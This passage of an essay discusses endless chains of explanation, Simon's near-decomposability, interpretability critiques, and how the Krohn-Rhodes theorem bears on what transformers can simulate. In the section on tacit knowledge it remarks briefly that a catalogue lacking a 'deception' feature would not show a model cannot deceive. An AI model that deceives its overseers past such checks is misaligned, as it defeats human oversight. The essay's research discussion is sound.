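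The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2012) replied that this example counts only against series that have an obvious outside cause, which an endless series may lack. Leibniz gave an example with no obvious outside cause. He imagined that a book on geometry has always existed and that scribes made every copy from an earlier one. The earlier copy explains each book's content, but the scribes could have copied in the same way if all the books had been Bibles. Billon (2023), in *A recipe for non-wellfounded but complete chains of explanations*, regards this as a simple counterexample to the principle.

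Thomas Oberle defended the principle in 2024, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument*. He takes "the collection" to mean its members one by one, so nothing is left to explain once each member has an explanation. This reading protects the principle, but it doesn't explain why the books are all about geometry. That is a definite question, and faithful copying doesn't answer it, however many copies are made.

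### Whether physics has found a last level

Several years before he used the borrowing argument, Schaffer argued in *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003) that there is no good evidence for a last level. As he reconstructed it, the case from physics for a last level depends on three claims: that physicists will one day have a complete theory of the very small, that it will be a theory of particles, and that those particles will have no parts.

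He thought all three were unsupported. Albert Michelson said in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the great principles, but they later found structure inside the atom. Max Born expected in 1928 that physics would be over in six months, but physicists later found structure inside protons and neutrons. A complete theory might concern continuous fields instead of particles. Even a complete theory of particles would not show that the particles had no parts. Blaise Pascal imagined that every piece of matter contains a tiny universe with its own earth and sun, and that the matter in that universe contains still smaller ones. If the same laws held in all of them, one theory could cover every level.

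Schaffer called a division into parts "boring" if the properties of the whole already fix those of the parts. A complete theory would be evidence that all division below some level is boring. Physicists would then have a level that fixes everything else, though not necessarily a smallest thing. In 2003 he concluded that people should suspend judgement. The evidence he gave does not show that the series of levels is endless, and one would expect to find ever deeper structure for a while whether or not it ends.

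If every level has another below it, the view that only the lowest level really causes anything implies that nothing causes anything. Trogdon treats a similar argument as a reason to believe in a last level. Schaffer suggested in 2003 that if there is no last level, minds and mountains are as real and as capable of causing things as mesons are.

### An endless explanation that leaves nothing out

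Most defenders of endless explanations accept that such explanations are incomplete. Billon argues that some are complete, meaning that they explain everything about the series except the laws that lead from one member to the next. In Leibniz's example, the law is that scribes copy faithfully, which is compatible with any book, but other laws allow fewer possibilities.

One of Billon's examples concerns a plastic stick that workers have adjusted one after another, with no first worker. Each worker halves the difference between the stick's length and a fixed target. The amount of plastic limits how short or long the stick can be. Suppose the target is 10 centimetres and the limits are 5 and 15. The stick must now be exactly 10 centimetres long. If it were 11, it would have been 2 centimetres off the target one adjustment ago, 4 off two adjustments ago and 8 off three adjustments ago, which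 is outside the limits. The same happens with any other length except 10, because the difference doubles with each step back.

| Adjustments ago | Difference from 10 cm | Length of the stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 11 cm |
| 1 | 2 cm | 12 cm |
| 2 | 4 cm | 14 cm |
| 3 | 8 cm | 18 cm, which is impossible |

Any other difference, however small, also becomes too large after enough doublings. The stick must therefore be exactly 10 centimetres long, now and at every earlier stage. A finite line of workers would not determine the exact length. After ten adjustments from an unknown starting length, the stick could be any length within about 0.005 centimetres of the target. So the fact that the series is endless is part of the explanation.

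Billon derives general conditions for a complete explanation when the same rule f leads from each member to the next. For the stick, f(x) = (x + 10)/2. Exactly one value must satisfy f(x) = x, and applying f repeatedly must lead to that value from any starting point. The scribes' case fails this test because their rule, f(x) = x, leaves every book as it is. A memory chip that had been rewriting the same bit forever would fail too, since the rule preserves a 0 as well as a 1.

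He also proves that two conditions together are enough, provided that the space of possible values has no gaps. The values must stay within limits, and f must shrink distances by at least a fixed proportion:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y|, for some k less than 1.

For the stick, k is ½. The limits matter because without them the stick could be 11 centimetres long now and, going back in time, have been 12, 14, 18 and 26 centimetres long.

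The conditions also apply to wholes and parts. A square divides into four smaller squares, each of which divides into four more, and so on forever. Triangles divide into four triangles in the same way, so the endless division does not explain why a figure is square. Suppose instead that a figure consists of three half-size copies of another figure, one at each corner of a given triangle. That other figure consists of three half-size copies of a third, placed in the same way, and so on without end. Within a bounded region, the only shape that fits this description is the Sierpinski gasket, a triangle full of ever smaller triangular holes.

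One might object that the laws alone explain the state in these cases. Billon agrees that the earlier members of a complete series become irrelevant. He compares this with Ronald Fisher's explanation of why a population has about as many males as females. Natural selection cancels any departure from equal numbers, so we don't need to know last century's ratio to understand this century's. The comparison supports such explanations, but it also shows that they work only when the starting point doesn't matter. They leave the laws themselves unexplained unless something further explains them.

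### A digital machine without a bottom level

The computer described earlier, which multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, performs 25 operations once it has set its counter and total. It would perform the same 25 even if electrons had parts, and those parts had parts, without end, so the list that explains the multiplication is finite either way. The endless series of lower levels matters only if each level's power to explain depends on the level below it.

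In 2002, Bob Hale distinguished between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations. In a transmissive explanation, one thing has a property because another thing has the same property. In a non-transmissive explanation, the other thing may have the property too, but its having it plays no part. Explaining how a calculator adds by describing its logic gates is non-transmissive with respect to the property of being explained. The explanation uses the fact that an AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, but not the fact that something explains the gate's behaviour. An engineer who had tested the gates but knew nothing about transistors could give this explanation, and it would be correct.

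Explaining why something exists is different from explaining how it works. The gates exist because the transistors do, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on regress, it is plausible that explanations of existence are transmissive. An endless series might therefore fully explain how a calculator adds but leave open why there is a calculator at all.

Philosophers disagree about the condition partly because they ask for different things. Leibniz, Trogdon and the later Schaffer accept a version of it for reality or causal ability. Kit Fine wrote in 2010 that a truth in need of explanation should have an explanation that ends in truths that need none. Pruss and Richard Swinburne also want a complete explanation, one that leaves nothing puzzling. On the other side, Bliss and Priest hold that each member of an endless series has a satisfactory explanation in the next. Bohn, in *Indefinitely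 Descending Ground*, argues that facts can hold in virtue of further facts without end. Philip Quinn thought that a partial explanation can be adequate, depending on the context. Woodward's account of conditional irrelevance supports this side in the case of the calculator, since the voltages make no further difference to the display once the digits are fixed.

Accepting the condition would not make the list of 25 operations useless. Suppose that gates get their ability to cause things from the level below, and that they would have no such ability if the levels went down forever. Gates plainly do change voltages, so it would follow that physics has a last level, even if nobody has found it.

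The endless series would matter in a case Billon imagines, where a digital tree exists only as a simulation on a computer, which is itself part of a simulation on another computer, and so on without end. Each layer gets its structure from the layer below, so nothing in the series explains why it is a simulation of a tree rather than of a bacterium. The same would be true of a calculator's program if it existed only as a copy at every layer. Actual computers can also simulate other computers, but only in a finite number of layers, and somebody wrote the program.

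## The view that some systems have no useful list of parts

The other views assume that a system has parts worth naming at some level. A calculator does, because engineers built it from adders and gates that they could test one at a time. Nobody assembled a brain or a trained neural network this way. Critics of decomposition argue that such systems may have no list of parts that would help anyone understand them.

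### The condition that decomposition needs

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they would need only about five hundred, because they can solve each dial separately.

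Decomposition saves effort in the same way, but only if the parts can vary more or less independently. They can in a nearly decomposable system, where the interactions between parts are weak. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature within hours, but temperature differences between rooms take days to even out.

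The smallest version has four cubicles in a square, two in each room. Suppose the temperature of a cubicle changes at r times its difference from its neighbour in the same room, plus ε times its difference from its neighbour across the wall. After a time t, the gaps have shrunk by these factors:

gap between the two rooms' averages: e^(−2εt)

gap between two cubicles in one room: about e^(−2rt), if ε is small

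If r is 1 per hour and ε is 0.01 per hour, a gap within a room halves about every 21 minutes, and the gap between the rooms halves about every 35 hours. For the first few hours, someone can study each room separately. After that, one thermometer per room is enough. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that nearly decomposable systems behave like a set of independent subsystems combined with a simpler system that has one variable per subsystem.

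If the wall is as thin as the partitions, so that ε equals r, both gaps halve every 21 minutes, and the rooms never settle at their own temperatures before the whole building settles. The rooms still exist, but they no longer help to describe how the heat moves.

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought that many natural ones are, for the reason his watchmaker story illustrates. But he also suggested that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure, in which case the known examples are a biased sample.

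Weak connections can also have large effects. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers calls Simon's assumption "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across parts are nonlinear and have effects that are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) makes a similar point about chaotic systems, in which a small difference at the start can lead to a large one later.

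A system can fail Simon's condition and still have a short list of parts. In the safe without clicks, turning one dial has no effect on the door unless the other nine are already right. The dials depend so heavily on one another that studying them one at a time from outside fails, but a locksmith could still explain the mechanism in a minute.

### Counting short descriptions

A counting argument shows that most possible states have no short explanation of any kind. Suppose a state is a string of n bits, and choose any language in which each description picks out at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings. A description more than k bits shorter than the string has at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

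1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

Fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ strings have a description that saves more than k bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) states that more than 99.9 per cent of strings have no description that saves more than 10 bits.

Changing the language does not avoid the problem, because a short name given to one string is then unavailable for any other. The layer of 512 neurons described earlier has 2⁵¹² possible patterns if we record only whether each neuron is on or off. Naming ten latents from the largest dictionary took 170 bits. Whatever the dictionary contains, fewer than 1 in 2³⁴¹ of these patterns can have a description that short.

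However, the argument is about possible states, and a trained network produces only some of them. Its weights are not a random string either, since training adjusts them to regularities in the data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right. The network's description length typically falls during this change, which suggests that it has replaced many separate memories with something more general.

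Failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists, because a string that looks random may have one that nobody has thought of. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) covers the proof that no program can compute, for every string, the length of its shortest description.

### A microprocessor with every part known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. The system was a chip from the MOS 6502 family, which ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

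They disabled the transistors one at a time by fixing each in its "on" state, and counted a game as stopped if the chip never drew the game's first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the rest, a little under half of the total, stopped none.

A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that some cells are specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions such as adding, and a game fails if it needs a function that the experimenters have broken. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the experiment showed which transistors were causally relevant but not what role they played.

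Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, even though they had no direct connection with it.

The complete wiring list did not solve the problem. A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", but the chip has only one physical type. An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. The wiring list includes all of these transistors but does not show which ones form an adder or what an adder is for.

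The chip has the kind of hierarchy that decomposition requires, so the study is evidence against the methods, not against decomposition. Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches. They suggest it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, or to make the chip repeat a single operation while they damaged it. Since these methods did not reveal the parts of a chip, their failure to reveal clear parts in a brain is weak evidence that the brain has none, though critics of decomposition often use this argument.

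### Rules for learning and the knowledge learned

Someone studying a trained network does not know in advance what to look for in place of adders. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that there is anything so simple to find. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and can inspect every weight, yet they cannot say how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

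Lillicrap and Kording argue that people need a compact description of something to understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. Good play seems to depend on so many rules that any short list would leave out much that matters.

Lillicrap and Kording think that a summary cannot replace much of our knowledge of the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the balloons in a famous song are red. None of these facts follows from the others. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise researchers to explain how a network learns, by describing its architecture, its learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces.

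The training code, the data and the random starting weights describe the trained network in one sense, since together they determine its final weights. But this description is a causal history, and it is the same whichever picture someone asks about. Someone who asks why the network called this picture a cat wants a constitutive explanation.

The balloon example also concerns all the knowledge stored in a network, rather than the part used on one input. A whole encyclopaedia is also hard to compress, but someone can explain how a reader found one answer in it without summarising the other entries. Similarly, a network may use only a small part of its knowledge on a given input.

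Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as one describes a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a rough model can be useful, and that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

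### The strong feature hypothesis

Features are the best-known candidate for the parts of a neural network. According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activations, and each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. A weaker hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, has considerable experimental support but does not imply the strong one.

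A larger dictionary may even be a worse description. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with nine entries may have one for each combination, such as "red circle", and miss the six directions the network uses. An extremely large dictionary could have an entry for every example in the data, which would explain nothing.

Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may use a counter that matches nothing in its input or output. Researchers who label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most would probably not recognise one that acts as a counter.

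A more basic objection draws on Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which argues that a system can have tacit knowledge, by being disposed to act in the right way, without containing an explicit statement of that knowledge. A chess player who pictures the board before moving still has to choose a move on the imagined board, so Ryle's regress applies here too. The chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because of a search through many possible continuations. It stores the result of that search but need not contain anything that represents a reason, such as "this protects the king".

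If networks have tacit knowledge, a complete catalogue of their features could still leave out something important. For instance, finding no feature for deception would not show that a model cannot deceive.

The chess example counts against a complete catalogue of what a system represents, but not against a list of its operations. AlphaZero's search has a short list of operations, none of which are ideas about chess. It repeatedly follows a promising line of play, evaluates the position it reaches, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. These steps explain why the program chose its move, except for the evaluation, which a neural network performs.

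### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the whole field of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule.

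The central argument for this view is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. Proponents argue that if a model could be compressed that much, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one in the first place. A summary would also omit the unusual cases that account for much of a large model's complexity and many of its risks.

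They also think the field's record is poor. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, the company's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

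The size argument is strong against the hope that a paragraph could predict everything a model will do, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. An explanation can leave out most of what a working copy would need. The engineer's account of the microprocessor, for example, explains how the chip works in a few sentences, although they don't contain enough detail to run Donkey Kong.

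Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, also has its own units. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Meteorologists also explain the weather by storms and fronts. These examples support starting at a higher level, which is compatible with the view that an explanation may stop where further detail makes no difference.

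The record of failures is harder to dismiss. Each failure could be the method's fault, as in the microprocessor study, but people who believe useful parts exist need to produce methods that find them.

### Explainable and understandable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) deny that complexity makes a network less explainable. They examine four philosophical accounts, on which scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws, by showing that statistical laws make it likely, by tracing causal processes, or by describing a mechanism. On all four, an explanation remains an explanation however long it becomes. Suppose a law and some observations together entail a result. If someone replaced the law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly entail it, the result would still follow, though fewer people could understand the argument.

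On their account, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand. They define interpretation as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be exact or approximate, and may cover the whole network or a single output.

By this standard, the wiring list and the physics of transistors already explain Donkey Kong. A critic could accept this and still call the explanation useless, so Erasmus and colleagues do not refute the claim that some systems have no useful list of parts. But their distinction shows that whether a list is useful depends on who uses it. A list too long for one person may be useful to a team with good software, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that future AI systems might understand networks that no human can.

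### Laws for the whole network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes learning mechanics, a programme that seeks mathematical laws of training and of coarse averages instead of beginning with a network's parts. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's average error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used, although no theory yet reliably predicts their exponents. Another result concerns the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. With the right rule for adjusting the settings to a network's width, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a much wider one. Engineers can therefore save computing power by tuning the learning rate on a small model and using the result for a large one.

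Researchers can use these scaling laws without identifying any features. The laws show that a system can have simple regularities even when its components, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. But they do not provide the compact working model that Lillicrap and Kording doubt anyone will find. A scaling law may predict how often a model will be wrong without explaining why it gave a particular wrong answer.

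Jamie Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They see it as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and expect each to help the other. Interpretability researchers discover phenomena that need a mathematical explanation, and a theory of training could show when their assumptions are true, such as that features are directions, that only a few features matter on any one input, and that researchers can locate a mechanism in a particular part of the network.

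Researchers also ask whether training favours networks that are simple by some precise measure, and whether this preference produces sparse features and circuits. If so, a theory of this preference could help predict which networks have parts that can be studied separately.

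## Whether irreducible operations exist independently of the vocabulary

If explanations end in elementary operations, a system should have the same elementary operations whatever language people use to describe it. Turing could only appeal to intuition when he called a clerk's steps hard to divide further. For logic circuits and finite-state machines, mathematicians have proved what determines whether an operation is irreducible.

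### One kind of gate is enough

A Boolean function takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. Engineers can build any such function from NOT, AND and OR by going through the rows of its table where the output is 1. Exclusive-or has two such rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

A set of gates is functionally complete if combinations of its gates can produce every Boolean function. The NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, is functionally complete on its own. So is the NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

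| Function | From NAND alone | From NOR alone |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a | NAND(a, a) | NOR(a, a) |
| a AND b | NAND(NAND(a, b), NAND(a, b)) | NOR(NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b)) |
| a OR b | NAND(NAND(a, a), NAND(b, b)) | NOR(NOR(a, b), NOR(a, b)) |

AND can be built from two NAND gates, with the first sending its output to both inputs of the second, or from three NOR gates. NAND is a single step for an engineer who has NAND gates but takes four gates for an engineer who has only NOR gates. AND, exclusive-or and the constant 1 also form a complete set, in which exclusive-or is elementary and OR is compound.

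The hardware does not always determine which operation is elementary either, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a NAND gate into a NOR gate, just as it turned AND into OR in the discussion of Searle. So no Boolean function is elementary in itself. But some facts about gates hold in every vocabulary. AND and OR cannot produce every Boolean function without NOT, because a circuit made only of them always gives 1 when all its inputs are 1. The choice between NAND and NOR also changes the length of an explanation, counted in gates, by a factor of four at most.

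### The Krohn-Rhodes theorem

Unlike the circuits above, a finite-state machine has memory. It has a finite number of states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and latest input. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem about the parts such machines need. As *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) states it, a cascade of "prime" machines can represent any finite-state machine, and the prime machines are of two kinds, flip-flops and simple groups.

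A flip-flop is a one-bit memory with three instructions: set the bit to 0, set it to 1, or leave it alone. Setting the bit destroys information because the memory keeps no record of its previous value.

A group is a collection of changes in which making any two in a row amounts to a single change in the collection, and each change can be undone by one in the collection. For example, turning the hour hand of a clock by whole hours gives a group of 12 changes. A group's order is the number of changes in it. Recording only whether each turn is an odd or even number of hours simplifies this group, since that determines whether two turns in a row add up to an odd or even number.

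A simple group has at least two changes, and the only simplification of this kind it allows is to treat all its changes as the same. The turns of a clock with a prime number of hours form a simple group. So do the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, a group called A₅.

A cascade is a sequence of machines in which the instruction each machine receives depends only on the input and the states of earlier machines. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) defines a cascade as simulating the original machine if a fixed map always gives the original machine's state from the states in the cascade. The cascade may have more states than the original.

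*Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011) notes that breaking down reversible changes leads to a whole catalogue of simple groups, whereas irreversible changes need only one irreducible unit, the flip-flop. Mathematicians have proved that their catalogue of the finite simple groups is complete. The proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the company Axiom Math turned it into a computer-checked version in October 2026. The catalogue is infinite because it contains a group for every prime number, but a machine with n states needs only groups that can permute n states, so any one machine has finitely many candidates.

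### A counter modulo 4

A counter modulo 4 counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again at 0. Two one-bit counters can do the same job. At each tick, the low bit flips, and the high bit flips only if the low bit was 1 before the tick, a dependence called the carry.

| Ticks so far | High bit | Low bit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

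Each bit is a simple group of order 2, whose two elements are flipping and not flipping. If an engineer cut the wire from the low bit to the high bit and made both flip at every tick, the result would be a different machine with the same parts, which returns to its starting state after two ticks instead of four.

A one-bit counter does not break down into a cascade of flip-flops. Suppose every input is a tick. The first flip-flop then gets the same instruction every time, so it stops changing after one tick. From then on the second also gets the same instruction every time, so it stops changing after two ticks, and so on. A cascade of ten flip-flops therefore settles after ten ticks at most, while the counter keeps changing at every tick. This argument does not depend on anyone's purposes or tools.

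### Two machines with the same parts

The parts of a machine do not determine what it does, even when all of them are irreducible. A counter modulo 6 and the symmetries of an equilateral triangle behave differently, but both break down into one part of order 2 and one of order 3.

The counter's parts are the remainders when the count is divided by 2 and by 3, which together identify the count. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 5 that leaves remainders of 1 and 2. Adding 3 changes only the first remainder, and adding 4 changes only the second, raising it by one, so the two parts need no connection.

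For the triangle, imagine a card with three equal sides, made of clear plastic, with one corner marked. One part of its state is which face is up, front or back. The other is which of three positions the marked corner is in, numbered 0, 1 and 2 clockwise. There are two moves:

- A flip turns the card over around the line through the marked corner and the centre, so the face changes and the corner stays where it is.
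- A turn rotates the card by a third of a circle in the direction of an arrow printed on it. The arrow points clockwise when the front is up and anticlockwise when the back is up.

A turn therefore moves the corner one position forward or back, depending on the face. The order-3 part needs input from the order-2 part, and the sequence of the moves now matters.

| Start | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
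| Counter at 0 | add 4, then add 3 | 1 |
| Counter at 0 | add 3, then add 4 | 1 |
| Front up, corner at 0 | turn, then flip | back up, corner at 1 |
| Front up, corner at 0 | flip, then turn | back up, corner at 2 |

Someone who knew only that a machine consisted of a two-way part and a three-way part could not tell which of these machines it was.

### What is unique and what is not

The Klein Project's article *The Enormous Theorem* compares the way finite groups are built from simple groups to the way whole numbers are built from primes. The comparison holds for the list of parts, since by the Jordan-Hölder theorem every way of breaking a finite group down into simple groups gives the same simple groups, each the same number of times. But unlike a list of primes, which determines their product, a list of simple groups doesn't always determine the group they build. For example, five different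 groups each break down into three simple groups of order 2.

Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, describes the Krohn-Rhodes theorem as a generalisation of Jordan-Hölder. It guarantees less uniqueness than Jordan-Hölder does. If a simple group occurs in a machine, it must occur within some component of every cascade that simulates the machine, much as a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. But the number of components, their order and their wiring can vary. Even the counter modulo 6 has several cascades. An engineer can leave its modulo-2 and modulo-3 parts unconnected, or treat them as digits with a carry, with either part as the low digit.

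The smallest number of layers of groups in any cascade for a machine does not depend on the choice of cascade, because it is a minimum over all of them. For decades, nobody knew whether a program could compute it for every machine. In June 2024 Stuart Margolis, John Rhodes and Anne Schilling announced a proof that one can.

The theorem's cascades can also be unwieldy. The version in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* allows up to 2ⁿ components for a machine with n states, or more than a million for 20 states. According to *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026), writing down the components of a cascade can take exponential space. A later component may need a separate instruction for every combination of the earlier components' states. If all components are one-bit machines, the twentieth may have to distinguish 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations.

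### Wires that run backwards

All of this assumes that information travels only forward down the line. Suppose instead that a flip-flop's own state affects the instruction it receives, so that at each tick it gets "set to 1" if it holds 0 and "set to 0" if it holds 1. The bit then flips at every tick, which makes a single flip-flop with feedback a one-bit counter, something no cascade of flip-flops without feedback can simulate.

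*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* gives Letichevsky's general result alongside that of Krohn and Rhodes. Letichevsky showed that a network of flip-flops can represent any finite-state machine if wires may run in any direction, so the simple groups are then not needed as components. *A Prime Decomposition of Probabilistic Automata* (2015) accordingly specifies that its components are prime with respect to the semidirect product, an algebraic way of combining machines in one direction.

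Cascades can be easier to understand than machines with feedback, because a person can understand each component before going on to the next, while feedback may require them to understand several at once. This is a good reason to look for cascades, and someone who believes in absolute elementary operations might also take it as a reason to think the cascade rule is the right one. But real circuits are full of feedback, and neither theorem shows that a machine's true parts are the ones that remain when people rule feedback out.

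The one-way rule is easier to defend for transformers because information goes only from earlier layers to later ones during a single pass over a text.

### What a shallow transformer can simulate

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates a state, so it can follow a finite-state machine step by step. A transformer handles all the inputs at once and has far fewer layers than a long text has words. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked which finite-state machines a transformer can still simulate in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*.

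A transformer can provably simulate any finite-state machine if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It does this by combining instructions before applying them to a state. Each pair of instructions is equivalent to a single instruction, so eight instructions can be reduced to one in three rounds, and a thousand in ten.

Liu and colleagues showed that a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate a solvable machine on inputs of any length. A machine is solvable if its only simple groups are counters modulo a prime. They used the Krohn-Rhodes theorem to break such a machine into flip-flops and counters, each of which a single layer can simulate. For a flip-flop, attention finds the latest instruction that set the bit. For a counter, attention adds up the ticks at all earlier positions, and the neurons in the same layer turn the total into a remainder. Each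 layer feeds only later layers, which provides the one-way wiring between the components.

The remaining machines contain a simple group such as A₅. One example tracks a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps the cups. Liu and colleagues say the smallest such machine has 60 states, the order of A₅, but the cup machine has only five. They proved that no fixed-depth transformer with reasonable limits on width and numerical precision can simulate these machines at every input length, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

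TC⁰ and NC¹ both concern circuits whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, but each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a certain number of them are 1. NC¹ circuits use gates with two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that computing the combined result of a long series of rearrangements from a group like A₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

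Most researchers think TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) names this difference as its only unproved assumption, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still assumes it. Proving that some functions need more than polynomial size is a major open problem even for threshold circuits two layers deep, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, A₅ would still be irreducible in a cascade, but the argument that fixed-depth transformers cannot handle it would fail.

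The limit also applies only to a single pass. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought) can go beyond TC⁰, and with unlimited steps it can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

### What trained transformers learned

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every finite-state machine they tried, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. These included machines with A₅. That result is consistent with the limit because seven rounds of pairing are enough for 100 inputs.

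The networks did not necessarily use the parts from the proof, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that they did. The clearest evidence comes from parity, the task of saying whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A parity machine is a one-bit counter, so it is irreducible in a cascade, but the trained transformers seem to have divided it by counting the 1s and then working out whether the total was odd or even. Their accuracy fell when 1s were more or less common than in training, which gave totals they had rarely seen, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network made no such errors, and neither did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state and attend mainly to recent positions.

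The parity machine has no variable for the count, so someone who searched these transformers only for the machine's irreducible parts would miss a step that explains the transformers' mistakes.

Another task involved a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end. This task is a particularly bad case for one standard form of the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, but a two-layer transformer can simulate it for a line of any length. The walker's position depends only on where it last touched a wall and how it has moved since. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as in their proof.

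### Other units for transformers

Later work has moved further from the original list of parts. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) develops a different theory of decomposition because transformers given inputs longer than those they trained on fail on the flip-flop, a basic unit of the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, but succeed on some tasks that no finite-state machine can do, such as ones that need unlimited counting. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) instead uses a 1973 refinement of the theorem with units weaker than the flip-flop, because different types of attention head can carry them out. These units can build only some of the machines that flip-flops can.

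*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* relates the units to ways of changing a variable in a program.

| Change to a variable | Example | Hardest unit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set it once | x = 4, permanently | a bit that inputs can set but not clear |
| Overwrite it | x = 4, later x = 2 | flip-flop |
| Update it from its own value | x = x + 5 | counter for a prime number |
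| Set it from other variables | swap x and y | simple groups such as A₅ |

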